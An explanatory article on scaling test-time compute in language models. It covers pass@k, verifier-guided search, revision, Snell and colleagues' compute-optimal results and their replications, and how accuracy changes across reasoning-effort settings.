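# Test-time compute scaling and Monte Carlo rollouts as evidence of where reasoning gains come from

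## What do test-time compute, reasoning traces and rollouts mean?

Test-time compute is the computation a language model uses to answer a question, as opposed to the computation used to train it. Developers long improved models mainly by training larger ones on more data. Letting a model do more work on each question has drawn a great deal of attention as a second approach since OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (2025), which write out long stretches of reasoning before they answer. Customers can now adjust how much work the model does. OpenAI's documentation lists effort levels from "none" to "max", and a separate "pro" mode that does more work still. Depending on the problem, OpenAI's models write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning, which customers pay for but cannot see.

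*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024), an early and influential study of this second route, compared several ways of spending a fixed amount of extra compute on competition mathematics. It also used Monte Carlo rollouts, a technique borrowed from *Math-Shepherd* (Wang and colleagues, 2023), to produce training data for a second model that grades solutions. Other researchers have since used rollouts to find out which parts of a model's reasoning mattered, but Snell and colleagues measured how much extra compute helps and did not trace the gains to particular pieces of reasoning.

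### How a model samples an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the result. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end. Researchers who use terms from reinforcement learning (training by reward) call the model a policy, meaning a set of probabilities over what to write next.

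Two samples from the same question differ because the model draws tokens at random, and early draws matter a lot. Suppose a model starts a geometry problem with coordinates 70% of the time and with similar triangles 30% of the time. Every later probability depends on the text so far, so the two solutions can have almost nothing in common. The temperature setting controls how far the draws stray from the most likely token. At temperature zero the program always takes the most likely token, which should make every run identical but often doesn't. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the differences to details such as the number of graphics chips and how many requests the system processes together. These slightly change how the system rounds numbers, and in reasoning models a tiny difference in an early token can grow into a different line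 of reasoning. So a model's accuracy on a single question is best treated as a probability, and one run is weak evidence of its value.

The reasoning trace is the text a model writes before its final answer. Older models produced one when a user asked them to work step by step, a method known as chain-of-thought prompting. Newer reasoning models learn in training to produce one unasked. The trace serves as working memory as well as explanation, because each intermediate result becomes part of the input for everything that follows. Researchers usually divide a trace into steps, but they do so in different ways. Snell and colleagues start a new step at every line break. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) splits at blank lines. By that count, the small open models it studied wrote dozens to more than a hundred steps per answer with their "thinking" mode off,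 and hundreds to more than a thousand with it on. "A step" can therefore mean quite different amounts of text. A prefix is the question plus the trace up to some chosen point.

### Spending compute in sequence or in parallel

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) separates the two basic ways to use more compute on a question according to whether later work depends on earlier work. In sequential scaling it does, and the standard example is a longer reasoning trace. In parallel scaling, the model answers the same question several times, and no attempt can draw on another.

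Experimenters can lengthen a trace with a technique called budget forcing. They block the token that would end the model's reasoning and append the word "Wait", so the model continues. They can also cut the reasoning short and make the model give its current best answer.

"Sequential" can also refer to a chain of complete answers, as it does in Snell and colleagues' experiments, where a model specially trained for revision writes each new answer with its most recent attempts in view. Evidence about these chains may not apply to longer traces, or vice versa. Revision can spoil an answer that was already right. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the net change in accuracy as (1 − p)r − pd, where p is the accuracy of the first answers, r is the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and d is the share of right answers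 that it ruins. The higher p is, the smaller d must be relative to r for revision to help. If revision repairs 20% of wrong answers and ruins 10% of right ones, a model that starts at 60% accuracy gains two percentage points, while one that starts at 80% loses four.

Parallel samples avoid this problem because an error in one attempt cannot carry over to another. But *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) notes that once repeated sampling has solved the easy problems, each further problem often takes exponentially more compute, and progress stalls at any practical compute budget. Parallel attempts also need a task that can be restarted. In Yang and colleagues' tests of software agents, where actions change the environment and cannot simply be undone, the models could draft several plans in parallel but could carry out only one.

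Whether parallel sampling or sequential revision works better depends on the measure. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) compares ten parallel samples with a chain of forty self-revisions for two open reasoning models. For the same number of tokens, parallel sampling did much more to raise the chance that at least one answer was right. Revision looks even worse when compared by compute, because a model attends to all the earlier text as it writes each new token, so a token late in a long chain takes more compute than one near the start of a fresh attempt. But this measure doesn't test whether the right answer can be picked out from the others. Snell and colleagues, who trained their model to revise and then selected one final answer, found a narrow advantage for sequential revision.

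### pass@1 and pass@k

The usual measures keep these two things apart. pass@1 is the chance that a single sample is correct. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. If the model solves a given problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so that

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, the chance of at least one success is about 18% with ten samples and about 87% with one hundred, since all one hundred fail with probability 0.98^100, or about 13%. The model is the same in both cases, and the chance rises only because it makes more attempts.

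*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) made pass@k a standard measure with a set of 164 programming problems that come with automatic tests. Its model, Codex, solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. Extra samples help much more on some problems than on others. On three of the problems, a single sample had a 90%, 17% and 0.5% chance of passing the tests. By the formula above, ten samples raise those chances to almost 100%, about 84% and about 5%, and a hundred samples raise the third to only about 39%.

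This unevenness matters when a benchmark reports a single average. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) defines pass@k for a whole benchmark by applying the formula to each problem and then averaging the results, and the order makes a big difference. If a benchmark has two problems, one that the model solves 4% of the time and one that it never solves, the average pass@1 is 2%, as in the example above. But pass@100 is about 49%, not the 87% that comes from applying the formula to the average, because no number of samples helps with the second problem.

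In practice nobody knows p, so researchers have to estimate. Chen and colleagues drew n = 200 samples per problem, counted the number c that were correct, and computed the share of all possible groups of k samples that would contain at least one correct one:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The method works only up to k = n. People do extrapolate further, and Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, proved that such forecasts generally rest on assumptions about how difficulty varies across problems, however many problems the benchmark contains. Using public data with 10,000 samples per problem, they worked out what an evaluation with just 16 samples each could have established about the failure rate at 1,000 samples. Across four combinations of model and benchmark, the highest failure rate that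 fitted the counts was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest. A reported pass@1000 deserves a check on how many samples the researchers actually drew.

### Choosing among the answers

pass@k assumes that somebody recognises the correct answer when it appears. For computer code with a thorough set of tests, or for proofs that a program can check, that is reasonable. For most questions it is not. Yang and colleagues split final accuracy into two factors: the chance that a correct candidate exists at all, multiplied by the chance that the selection method picks a correct one when it does.

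Difficulty in choosing a correct answer can cancel most of the gain from sampling more answers. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, sampled a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, up to 10,000 times on each of 128 competition mathematics problems. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. The methods they tried for choosing a final answer often missed the correct ones, and over the same range their largest improvement in accuracy was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

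The simplest of these methods is the majority vote, which picks the most common final answer. It needs no second model, and it works well when correct answers agree and wrong ones vary. It would probably fail on the 2% problem, because a hundred samples contain two correct answers on average and some wrong answer is likely to appear more often. It also requires answers that a program can compare. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) rules it out for coding tasks, where two correct programs may be written very differently.

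Best-of-N is the other common method. The model writes N answers, a verifier scores each one, and the system keeps the highest-scoring answer. The verifier is usually another trained model, either an outcome reward model (ORM), which gives one score to the whole answer, or a process reward model (PRM), which scores every step. If a ten-line solution contains an arithmetic slip in line four, a good ORM gives the whole solution one low score, while a good PRM gives high scores to the first three lines and lower ones from the slip onwards.

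Selection can also fail for technical reasons. Yang and colleagues took the programs that five inexpensive models had written for 100 coding tasks, 500 cases in all, and compared ways of choosing among the same candidates. When each model judged its own candidates, 376 submissions were correct, compared with 453 when the system ran the candidates on the worked examples supplied with each task. Much of that gap arose because the judging stage often returned no usable choice, and a rule that fell back on the first available program recovered 61 correct submissions. Figures for what test-time compute adds include the effects of such failures, which are worth checking for before drawing conclusions about reasoning.

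A PRM can guide a solution before it is finished, which an ORM does not do well. This verifier-guided search is the third way of using test-time compute, and it combines the parallel and sequential approaches. In beam search, for example, a model might write 16 possible first steps. The PRM scores them, the system keeps the best four, and the model writes four possible next steps for each, making 16 again. The cycle repeats until the solutions are complete. This directs compute to the lines of reasoning that the PRM rates as most promising, but those ratings may be wrong.

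### Rollouts and the two meanings of attribution

Training a PRM requires a score for every step in many solutions, and human graders are slow and expensive. Researchers can instead get those scores from the model itself, using Monte Carlo rollouts. They stop a trace at some point, restart the model from that prefix many times, and count how many of the continuations end in the correct answer. Each continuation is one rollout, and "Monte Carlo" means estimating a quantity by random sampling. Snell and colleagues ran 16 rollouts from each step of their training solutions. Singh and Singh, like many others, use "rollout" more broadly for any complete sample, including one that starts from the bare question. Below, the word means a continuation from a prefix, whether or not that prefix includes some reasoning.

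Comparing the counts before and after a step gives a rough idea of what the step contributed. This use is called "attribution", a word that covers two different questions.

One question is how much of a reasoning model's benchmark gain over its predecessor comes from reasoning at greater length, and how much from training. These are hard to separate because the same training usually changes both how long a model reasons and how well. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "internal scaling" for models that have learned in training to determine how long to reason. Suppose such a model scores 70% where the older version scored 40%, and its traces are ten times as long. The scores and trace lengths are not enough to tell whether the extra length produced the gain, the model became better at every line it writes, or the new training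 taught it to use length that the older version would have wasted.

The other question is which steps in a single trace produced the answer. Du and colleagues give an example from a geometry problem in which a model twice checks for an error, first in the problem setup and later in the coordinates of point A. The two remarks read much alike, so someone reading the trace would have little reason to think one mattered more than the other. According to the rollouts, the first made no difference to the model's chance of reaching its correct final answer, while the second, which uncovered a sign error, raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%.

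Rollouts suit this second question because they hold the model fixed and change only the text it continues from. For the same reason, they do not directly answer the first. We can know that the remark about point A rescued the solution without knowing whether the older model would have made the same remark if allowed to write for longer, or whether the habit of going back to check coordinates came from training.

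## What did Snell et al. find about extra compute at test time?

Snell and colleagues gave a language model a fixed amount of extra compute per question, measured how much more accurate it became, and compared the result with that of a much larger model. The extra compute helped a good deal on questions the model already answered correctly some of the time, but very little on questions it almost never got right. The best way to use the compute also depended on how hard the question was for that model. The study dates from August 2024, shortly before OpenAI released o1, and its main experiments use one model and one benchmark.

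Snell and colleagues tested PaLM 2-S*, a fairly small Google model also known as Codey, on MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems with 12,000 questions for training and 500 for testing. They expected extra compute to help most when a model already has the knowledge it needs and the difficulty lies in drawing inferences from it. They also wanted a model that scored well above zero on MATH but still had plenty of room to improve.

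### Choosing a method for each question

Snell et al. measured difficulty by sampling 2,048 answers to each test question and calculating the share that were correct. They then sorted the questions into five bins of about 100, from easiest to hardest. These bins predicted the effect of extra compute better than MATH's own difficulty labels did.

They then defined the "compute-optimal" strategy for a question q and a budget of N samples:

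θ*(q, N) = argmax over θ of E[ 1{y = y*(q)} ], with y drawn from Target(θ, N, q).

Here θ stands for the settings, such as which search method to use or how to divide the budget between fresh attempts and revisions. Target(θ, N, q) is the distribution of answers the system gives with those settings, and y*(q) is the correct answer. The term in braces equals 1 when the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, so its expected value E is the chance of a correct answer. The rule is to pick the settings that make a correct answer most likely within the budget.

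Nobody can apply this rule directly to a new question, because it requires knowing the answer. Snell and colleagues approximated it by choosing the best settings for each difficulty bin and using them for every question in that bin. To avoid choosing and testing on the same questions, they split each bin in two, chose the settings on one half, measured accuracy on the other, and swapped the halves. They also made a second set of bins without using the correct answers, by averaging a verifier's scores over the same 2,048 samples. They call the first set "oracle" difficulty and the second "predicted" difficulty.

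### Searching with a verifier

Snell et al. first kept the model fixed and varied how a verifier chose among its outputs. The verifier was a PRM they trained on rollouts from PaLM 2-S*. Their earlier PRM, trained on public human labels, was so easy to exploit that even best-of-N often picked bad answers. They suspected that the labels transferred poorly because the labeled solutions came from GPT-4.

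Their version of best-of-N scores each solution by the PRM's prediction at its last step. It then adds up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer and picks the answer with the highest total. If three solutions end in 12 and score 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4, the total for 12 is 1.3, so it is chosen over 15, which has a single solution scoring 0.9.

Snell and colleagues ran the beam search described earlier for up to 40 rounds, with N candidates per step and M continuations sampled from each candidate they kept. They tried M = 4 and M = √N. They also tested lookahead search, in which the model continues from each step for k further steps at temperature zero before the step is scored. The PRM's score at the end of that continuation becomes the score of the original step. This should give better estimates, but each candidate requires generating k + 1 steps, so the search uses N × (k + 1)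 samples. With k = 3, a budget of 256 samples allows only 64 beams.

At small budgets beam search clearly beat best-of-N. Its lead shrank as the budget grew, and at large budgets it often fell behind. Lookahead search generally did worse than the other methods for the same budget. The averages hide a large difference between easy and hard questions, which Snell and colleagues found by comparing budgets of 4, 16, 64 and 256 samples:

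- In bins 1 and 2, the easiest, beam search became less accurate as the budget grew, while best-of-N did not.
- In bins 3 and 4, beam search consistently beat best-of-N.
- In bin 5, no method made much progress.

Over-optimisation of the verifier probably causes the decline on easy questions. Any learned verifier sometimes gives a high score to a bad step. The top-scoring candidate is probably good when there are only a handful, but with hundreds it is more likely to be one the verifier has badly misjudged. Beam search is more exposed to this problem because it selects by score at every step, while best-of-N selects only once. Snell and colleagues found some solutions padded with repetitive steps that added no information, and others that had shrunk to one or two steps. On easy questions, most ordinary samples are already correct, so search has little to improve and the verifier's errors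 can only make results worse. On harder questions, good starts are rare, so search can help even when the verifier is unreliable.

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, put this into a formula. Suppose one candidate is correct, the rest are wrong, and the correct one is better by Δ on the verifier's scale. Each score also contains random error with standard deviation σ. The best score among the wrong candidates then tends to exceed their true quality by about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)), where n is the number of candidates. The correct candidate gets no such bonus because there is only one of it. Setting the bonus equal to Δ gives the largest pool in which search should still help:

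n = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²).

The limit is between two and three candidates if Δ equals σ, about 8 if Δ is twice σ, and about 91 if Δ is three times σ. A modest improvement in the verifier therefore allows a much wider search.

Dalal and colleagues tested this on 5,975 questions with three open models of about 7 billion parameters. When a PRM guided the search, accuracy rose by 3.4 to 8.9 percentage points at the widest setting, 16 candidates per step. When the model's own confidence in its text guided the search, accuracy did not improve for one model and fell by 3.9 and 5.4 points for the other two. This is good evidence that the quality of the scores determines whether search helps, but the experiments stopped before PRM-guided search became harmful. The formula also doesn't explain why Snell and colleagues saw the harm on easy questions, since a single correct candidate among many wrong ones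 better describes a hard question.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that guided beam search beat plain repeated sampling when each method produced one finished solution, but fell behind when each produced 32. They used rollouts to check which partial solutions could still succeed. In 77% to 89% of failed searches, the verifier had at some step discarded all the partial solutions that could.

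Yu and colleagues found the opposite pattern by difficulty from Snell and colleagues. At 32 solutions, PRM-guided search trailed independent attempts by 11.6 points on the easiest MATH level and by 37.8 on the hardest. Much of this conflict probably comes from how Yu and colleagues measured success. They counted a question as solved if any finished solution was correct, which favours independent attempts because they differ more from one another. On easy questions, both methods will usually produce at least one correct solution out of 32, which limits the gap between them.

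### Revising earlier answers

The other set of experiments changed what the model wrote. Asking existing models to correct themselves tends not to work on reasoning problems, so Snell and colleagues trained PaLM 2-S* to revise its answers. They sampled 64 answers to each training question and built artificial histories in which up to four wrong answers come before a correct one. For the last wrong answer, they chose the one that most resembled the correct answer, character by character, so that the model would learn to fix mistakes and be less likely to ignore the earlier attempts and start again.

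The trained model could keep revising well past four attempts, although it saw only the latest four, and its accuracy gradually rose over successive revisions. But during training, the earlier attempts it saw were always wrong, and at test time it changed about 38% of correct answers into wrong ones.

The earlier formula for net gain from revision, (1 − p)r − pd, shows why the model could still improve. With d = 0.38, a model that is right 20% of the time needs to repair 9.5% of its wrong answers to break even, while one that is right 60% of the time needs to repair 57%. The revision model's accuracy at any single step was only about 17% to 26%, so it had many errors to repair.

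A correct answer may appear anywhere in a chain of revisions, so Snell and colleagues used a majority vote or a verifier to choose from all the answers in it. They trained a new ORM as the verifier because their original PRM worked less well on revised answers. Revision narrowly outperformed separate attempts with either selection method.

Snell and colleagues then tried dividing the budget between chains of revisions and separate attempts. With 16 answers, the model can write one chain of 16, two chains of eight, four chains of four, or 16 separate answers. A single long chain worked best on easy questions, while several chains with several revisions each worked best on harder ones. They suggest that revision improves an approach that is already roughly right, while fresh attempts let the model try a different one.

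Snell, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to improve the revision model further with a simple form of reinforcement learning, but additional revisions then made accuracy substantially worse. They report this in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Parameters*, the conference version of the study. They suspected that the new training data had strengthened misleading patterns, so that the model failed to learn how to revise.

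### How much compute the strategy saves

The study's best-known figure is a fourfold reduction in compute. With revisions, choosing the mix by difficulty gave higher accuracy at 64 samples than best-of-N did at 256. With search, choosing between beam search and best-of-N by difficulty let 16 samples nearly match 64. Snell and colleagues describe the reduction as "more than 4×" in their abstract, "up to 4×" in their results and "2−4×" in their closing discussion. The last seems the fairest summary. For search, some of the advantage faded at large budgets when they used predicted difficulty, which is the only kind available in practice.

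None of these figures include the compute used to estimate how hard a question is. That took 2,048 samples per question, so the 64-sample strategy used 2,112 in total, more than eight times as many as the 256-sample baseline it beat. Snell and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that a system could reuse some of those samples to answer the question, and that a model trained to predict difficulty from the question alone would need far less compute, but they built neither. The fourfold saving is therefore an estimate of what a developer could gain if difficulty were already known. It is still unclear how much of the saving would remain if difficulty were estimated with less compute and less accuracy.

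### Comparison with a model 14 times larger

In their final experiment, Snell and colleagues tested whether a developer with more compute should train a bigger model or use more compute on each question with a small one. They compared the two options in FLOPs, the number of basic arithmetic operations required. For a model with P parameters, training on D_pre tokens takes about X = 6 × P × D_pre operations, and generating D_inf tokens after training takes about Y = 2 × P × D_inf.

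A model with M times as many parameters multiplies both costs by M. If the small model instead multiplies only its cost in use, by a factor k, the totals match when

X + kY = M(X + Y), so k = M + (M − 1)X/Y.

Let R be the number of tokens generated in use divided by the number of training tokens. Then X/Y = 3/R, and

k = M + 3(M − 1)/R.

With M = 14, the formula becomes 14 + 39/R. Snell and colleagues chose three values of R:

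| Use of the model | R | Compute multiplier for the small model |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.16 | about 258 |
| Moderate | 0.79 | about 63 |
| Heavy | 22 | about 16 |

The multiplier is large under light use because the small model saves a lot of training compute, and that saving is divided among few questions. A developer generating data to train a later model might be in this position. A popular product is more likely to get heavy use, which makes the multiplier smaller. It never falls below 14, because the larger model uses 14 times as much compute per token.

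On easy questions under light use, the small model with revisions was 21.6% more accurate than the large one. It was 3.5% ahead on medium questions under moderate use and 37.2% behind on hard questions under heavy use. With search instead of revisions, the small model was 19.1% ahead, 35.6% behind and 52.9% behind in the same three cases. These are relative differences, so a lead of 21.6% over a model that scores 50% means a score of about 61%. Snell and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of compute are not interchangeable one for one. Extra compute at test time can replace a larger model on easy and medium questions or under light use, but the larger model works better on hard questions and under heavy use.

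The comparison favors the small model more than it may appear to. The large model gave a single answer with no extra compute, so the experiment doesn't test training a larger model and also sampling it several times. The 2024 formula also omits the verifier's compute. The conference version doubles inference compute to account for it, and with R values of 0.08, 0.40 and 11, the three multipliers barely change. But this also doubles the large model's inference compute, although that model uses no verifier. Counting verification only for the small model changes the formula to M/2 + 1.5(M − 1)/R and gives multipliers of about 251, 56 and 9. The correction makes little difference under light use but nearly halves the small model's budget under heavy use, where the small model was already losing on hard questions.

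FLOPs also leave out the time that chips spend moving data in and out of memory. Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, included this time for a family of models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. As a model writes, it repeatedly reads stored information about the earlier text, which takes up a lot of memory even for small models. For 32,000 tokens, the 0.6-billion-parameter model needed 3.5 gigabytes, almost three times the size of the model itself, while the 32-billion-parameter model needed only 8 gigabytes. Up to about 14 billion parameters, moving to a larger model was a better use of resources than longer traces or more samples. The threshold was about 7 billion in a second family, so it varies between families, but the results suggest that comparisons based on FLOPs overrate very small models.

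The main conclusion still held with a somewhat weaker verifier. When Snell and colleagues randomly reversed 20% of the PRM's scores, the small model could still beat the large one on easy and medium questions under light use. A majority vote over ordinary samples generally lost to the large model, but a majority vote over samples from the revision model could beat it without any verifier.

### The hardest questions

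The weak results in bin 5 limit what we can claim for any of these methods. If the model almost never produces a correct solution, a verifier rarely has one to choose, and revision starts from answers that are far from correct. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, proved a related limit for majority voting. As the number of samples grows, accuracy levels off at the share of questions for which the correct answer is the model's most probable answer.

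Bin 5 is also specific to PaLM 2-S*. Its problems were out of that model's reach in 2024, but later models solve many of them easily, so the bin is a poor guide to which problems are hard for extra compute in general. Snell and colleagues repeated the comparison of beam search and best-of-N on two other versions of PaLM 2 and saw similar patterns, but all three models belong to one family. They also said it was unclear how far the findings would extend beyond mathematics and other subjects with easily checked answers.

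### What replications changed

Hugging Face's *Scaling test-time compute with open models*, published in December 2024, tested the search methods on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, using the same 500 questions. Four beams matched the accuracy of best-of-N with 16 samples, and 16 beams matched 256 samples, a bigger saving than Snell and colleagues had found. Beam search again did worse than best-of-N on easy questions at large budgets, but this time it gave consistent gains in the hardest bin as well.

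The search trees suggested another reason for the trouble on easy questions. When one step received a very high score, nearly all the beams soon descended from it, and the search lost its variety. Hugging Face addressed this by splitting the beams into groups, so that beams from one group could not replace those in another. This method, which it called diverse verifier tree search (DVTS), worked better than ordinary beam search at large budgets but worse at small ones. With the method chosen according to difficulty, a model with 3 billion parameters beat one with 70 billion.

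Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, ran the broadest follow-up, with models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and seven PRMs. Their main correction is that the best method depends on the verifier as well as the question. Snell and colleagues had trained their PRM on solutions from the same model it later guided, which is too expensive to do for every new model. With PRMs trained on other models' solutions, the results varied widely. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, search improved strongly with compute under some PRMs but did worse than a simple majority vote under others. Liu and colleagues therefore revised the compute-optimal rule so that the choice of settings also depends on the verifier.

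The best method also depended on model size. Below 7 billion parameters, best-of-N was better for easy questions and beam search for harder ones, much as Snell and colleagues found. From 7 to 32 billion, DVTS did well on easy and medium questions and beam search on hard ones. At 72 billion, best-of-N was best for all difficulties. Stronger models apparently benefit less from guidance at each step, so the advice to use beam search on harder questions may not apply to large models.

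The five difficulty bins also worked poorly for the larger models. Qwen2.5-72B answered 76.2% of the test questions correctly at least 80% of the time, so several of five equal bins would contain only questions it nearly always gets right. Liu and colleagues used fixed thresholds instead. They called a question easy if the model solved it at least half the time, hard if it succeeded less than 10% of the time, and medium in between.

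The result in their title held on only one of two benchmarks. With 512 samples per question, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 72.2% on the 500 MATH questions, against 71.4% for a single answer from the 405-billion-parameter model. On AIME24, a set of 30 harder competition problems, the small model solved three (10.0%) and the large one solved seven (23.3%). A 3-billion-parameter model beat the largest Llama on both benchmarks, though by only two problems on AIME24.

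Liu and colleagues also report that small models reduced total compute by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Almost all of that saving comes from training. For the 3-billion-parameter model, answering the questions took about two-millionths of the compute used to train it, so the comparison assumes an R very close to zero. The model used 28% less compute than the largest Llama to answer the questions, but that figure appears to leave out the verifier. The verifiers had up to 72 billion parameters. If one that large read every token the small model wrote, it would use more than twenty times as much compute as the small model, and the 28% saving would disappear.

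They found that gains shrank as models became stronger. On MATH, compute-optimal scaling raised the 1-billion-parameter Llama from 26.0% to 66.2%, but Qwen2.5-72B only from 83.8% to 91.8%. However, Qwen had much less room to improve, and scaling removed a similar share of each model's errors, about 54% for Llama and 49% for Qwen. The MATH results alone are therefore weak evidence that more capable models benefit less.

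Beam search has done badly in some later tests, but the verifier again matters. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, tested eight open models on AIME problems and graduate-level science questions, and found that wider beams either left accuracy unchanged or reduced it. Their search used no PRM and kept the text to which the model assigned the highest probability, so it is closer to the confidence-guided search that failed for Dalal and colleagues than to a replication of Snell and colleagues. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) still reports that a 3-billion-parameter model using search with a PRM reached accuracy comparable to that of a 32-billion-parameter model on three mathematics datasets.

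In the conference version, Snell and colleagues cite work by Hugging Face and by Liu and colleagues as independent reproductions of their main findings. That description is fair for the findings on search and for the broader claim that a small model with extra compute can beat a larger one. But neither group tested revision, which had produced the stronger results in the comparison with the larger model.

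Liu and colleagues compared search with a model trained to reason at length. With search and a 72-billion-parameter verifier, Qwen2.5-7B scored 91.0% on MATH and 36.7% on AIME24. A model of the same size trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning traces scored 92.4% and 63.3% with one answer per question.

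## How does accuracy change as a model reasons for longer?

Accuracy usually rises as a model reasons for longer, but each further gain takes more tokens than the last, and on some tasks accuracy levels off or falls. Comparing effort settings makes this easy to see in current models. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, runs each setting through its Intelligence Index, which combines tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* covers five settings of a model that OpenAI released in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* covers the same model on a benchmark of interactive environments, using two versions of the harness (the software that connects a model to its task). With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while the other harness preserves its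 reasoning from one request to the next.

| Effort | Index tokens (millions) | Index score | ARC-AGI-3, notes only | ARC-AGI-3, reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 10.3 | 43 | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 18.2 | 52 | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 25.6 | 55 | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 32.3 | 55 | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Max | 54.3 | 57 | 62.7% | 98.6% |

From low to medium effort, Astra generated 77% more tokens on the Index and gained nine points. From medium to max effort, its token count tripled and it gained five more. Each doubling of tokens therefore added about 11 points in the first step and about three in the second.

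The ARC-AGI-3 results depend heavily on the harness. With notes only, the score more than tripled from low to max effort, although the model did twice as well with reasoning switched off as it did at low effort. With its reasoning preserved, it came close to the maximum at every setting. With the standard harness, the run cost $38,166 at low effort but only $26,098 at max effort, probably because a model that plans better needs fewer moves. Accuracy can therefore look quite different when plotted against effort per request than when plotted against total compute.

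Other models gain different amounts. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 used 11 times as many tokens at max effort as at low effort and rose from 58 to 66 on an older version of the Index, a little over two points per doubling of tokens. It also found that Claude Opus 5 scored 407 Elo points higher at its strongest setting than at its weakest on GDPval-AA v2, a test based on work from 44 occupations, while using about eight times the tokens. On the usual Elo scale, the strongest setting would win about 91% of direct comparisons with the weakest.

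Token counts are a poor basis for comparing models. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the two models scored the same at max effort, but Astra wrote about a third as many tokens per task. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, models trained with more compute scored higher at any given token budget.

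The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied much longer runs in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), which gave models budgets of 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt on seven benchmarks. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 percentage points on FrontierMath, a test of expert-level mathematics. Going from 64,000 to 5 million added 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields. But accuracy rose only 0.3 points on the software benchmark SWE-Bench Pro when the budget went from 16 million to 30 million, and by the same amount on HealthBench, a test of clinical reasoning, when it went from 16,000 to 10 million. On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the variation in gains between models was almost as large as the average gain, and the FrontierMath sample had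 only 12 problems.

These curves measure something closer to pass@k than to ordinary accuracy. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers and gave credit from the first correct one onward, so their curves can never go down. In half of the runs on the main benchmarks, they also told the model whether each answer was right. When they scored only the first or last answer in the runs without this feedback, the success rate fell on most benchmarks. It fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then moved away from it. They also limited each call to 16,000 reasoning tokens, so the longer runs consist of more calls, tool use and resubmissions, and provide little evidence about a single very long trace.

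### What a straight line on a logarithmic axis means

Curves like these became prominent in September 2024, when OpenAI introduced o1 with a chart of its accuracy on AIME problems against test-time compute. The points lay close to a straight line, but the compute axis was logarithmic, which means that each equal step to the right multiplies the compute by the same factor. Such a line has the form

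accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(T),

where T is the number of tokens and b is the gain from using ten times as many. Suppose b is 20 percentage points and the model starts with 1,000 tokens. Ten more points require about 3,200 tokens, the next ten require 10,000, and the ten after that about 32,000. Every gain of ten points multiplies the bill by 3.2. The value of one extra token also falls in proportion to the number already used, so a token at the 10,000 mark adds a tenth as much as one at the 1,000 mark.

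Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) argues that many readers took o1's chart for steady progress when it showed that the compute required was rising rapidly. Exponential growth in compute is typical of brute force, and the repeated-sampling curves of Brown and colleagues also look nearly straight between about 20% and 80%. OpenAI put no numbers on the compute axis, so the chart gives little evidence of whether o1's reasoning did better than repeated sampling. A better test than the shape of one curve is whether a new method reaches the same accuracy with fewer tokens, gains accuracy faster as tokens increase, or levels off at a higher score than the old one.

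Comparing two models at the same cost requires results from overlapping budgets, which developers have not always provided. OpenAI's o3 scored up to 88% on the first ARC-AGI benchmark, compared with 32% for o1. But the most expensive version of o3 used over 1,000 times as much compute as the cheapest version of o1, and Forethought notes that the two models never ran at the same cost.

An accuracy curve can't stay straight forever, because it must level off at 100% or at the share of questions the model can answer. For measures without such a ceiling, METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, describes a second common pattern, in which the score follows a power law. Each doubling of spending then multiplies the score by a constant, instead of adding a constant as it does on a logarithmic line. Astra's Index scores fit neither pattern well, because the gain from each doubling shrinks both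 in absolute terms and as a proportion of the score.

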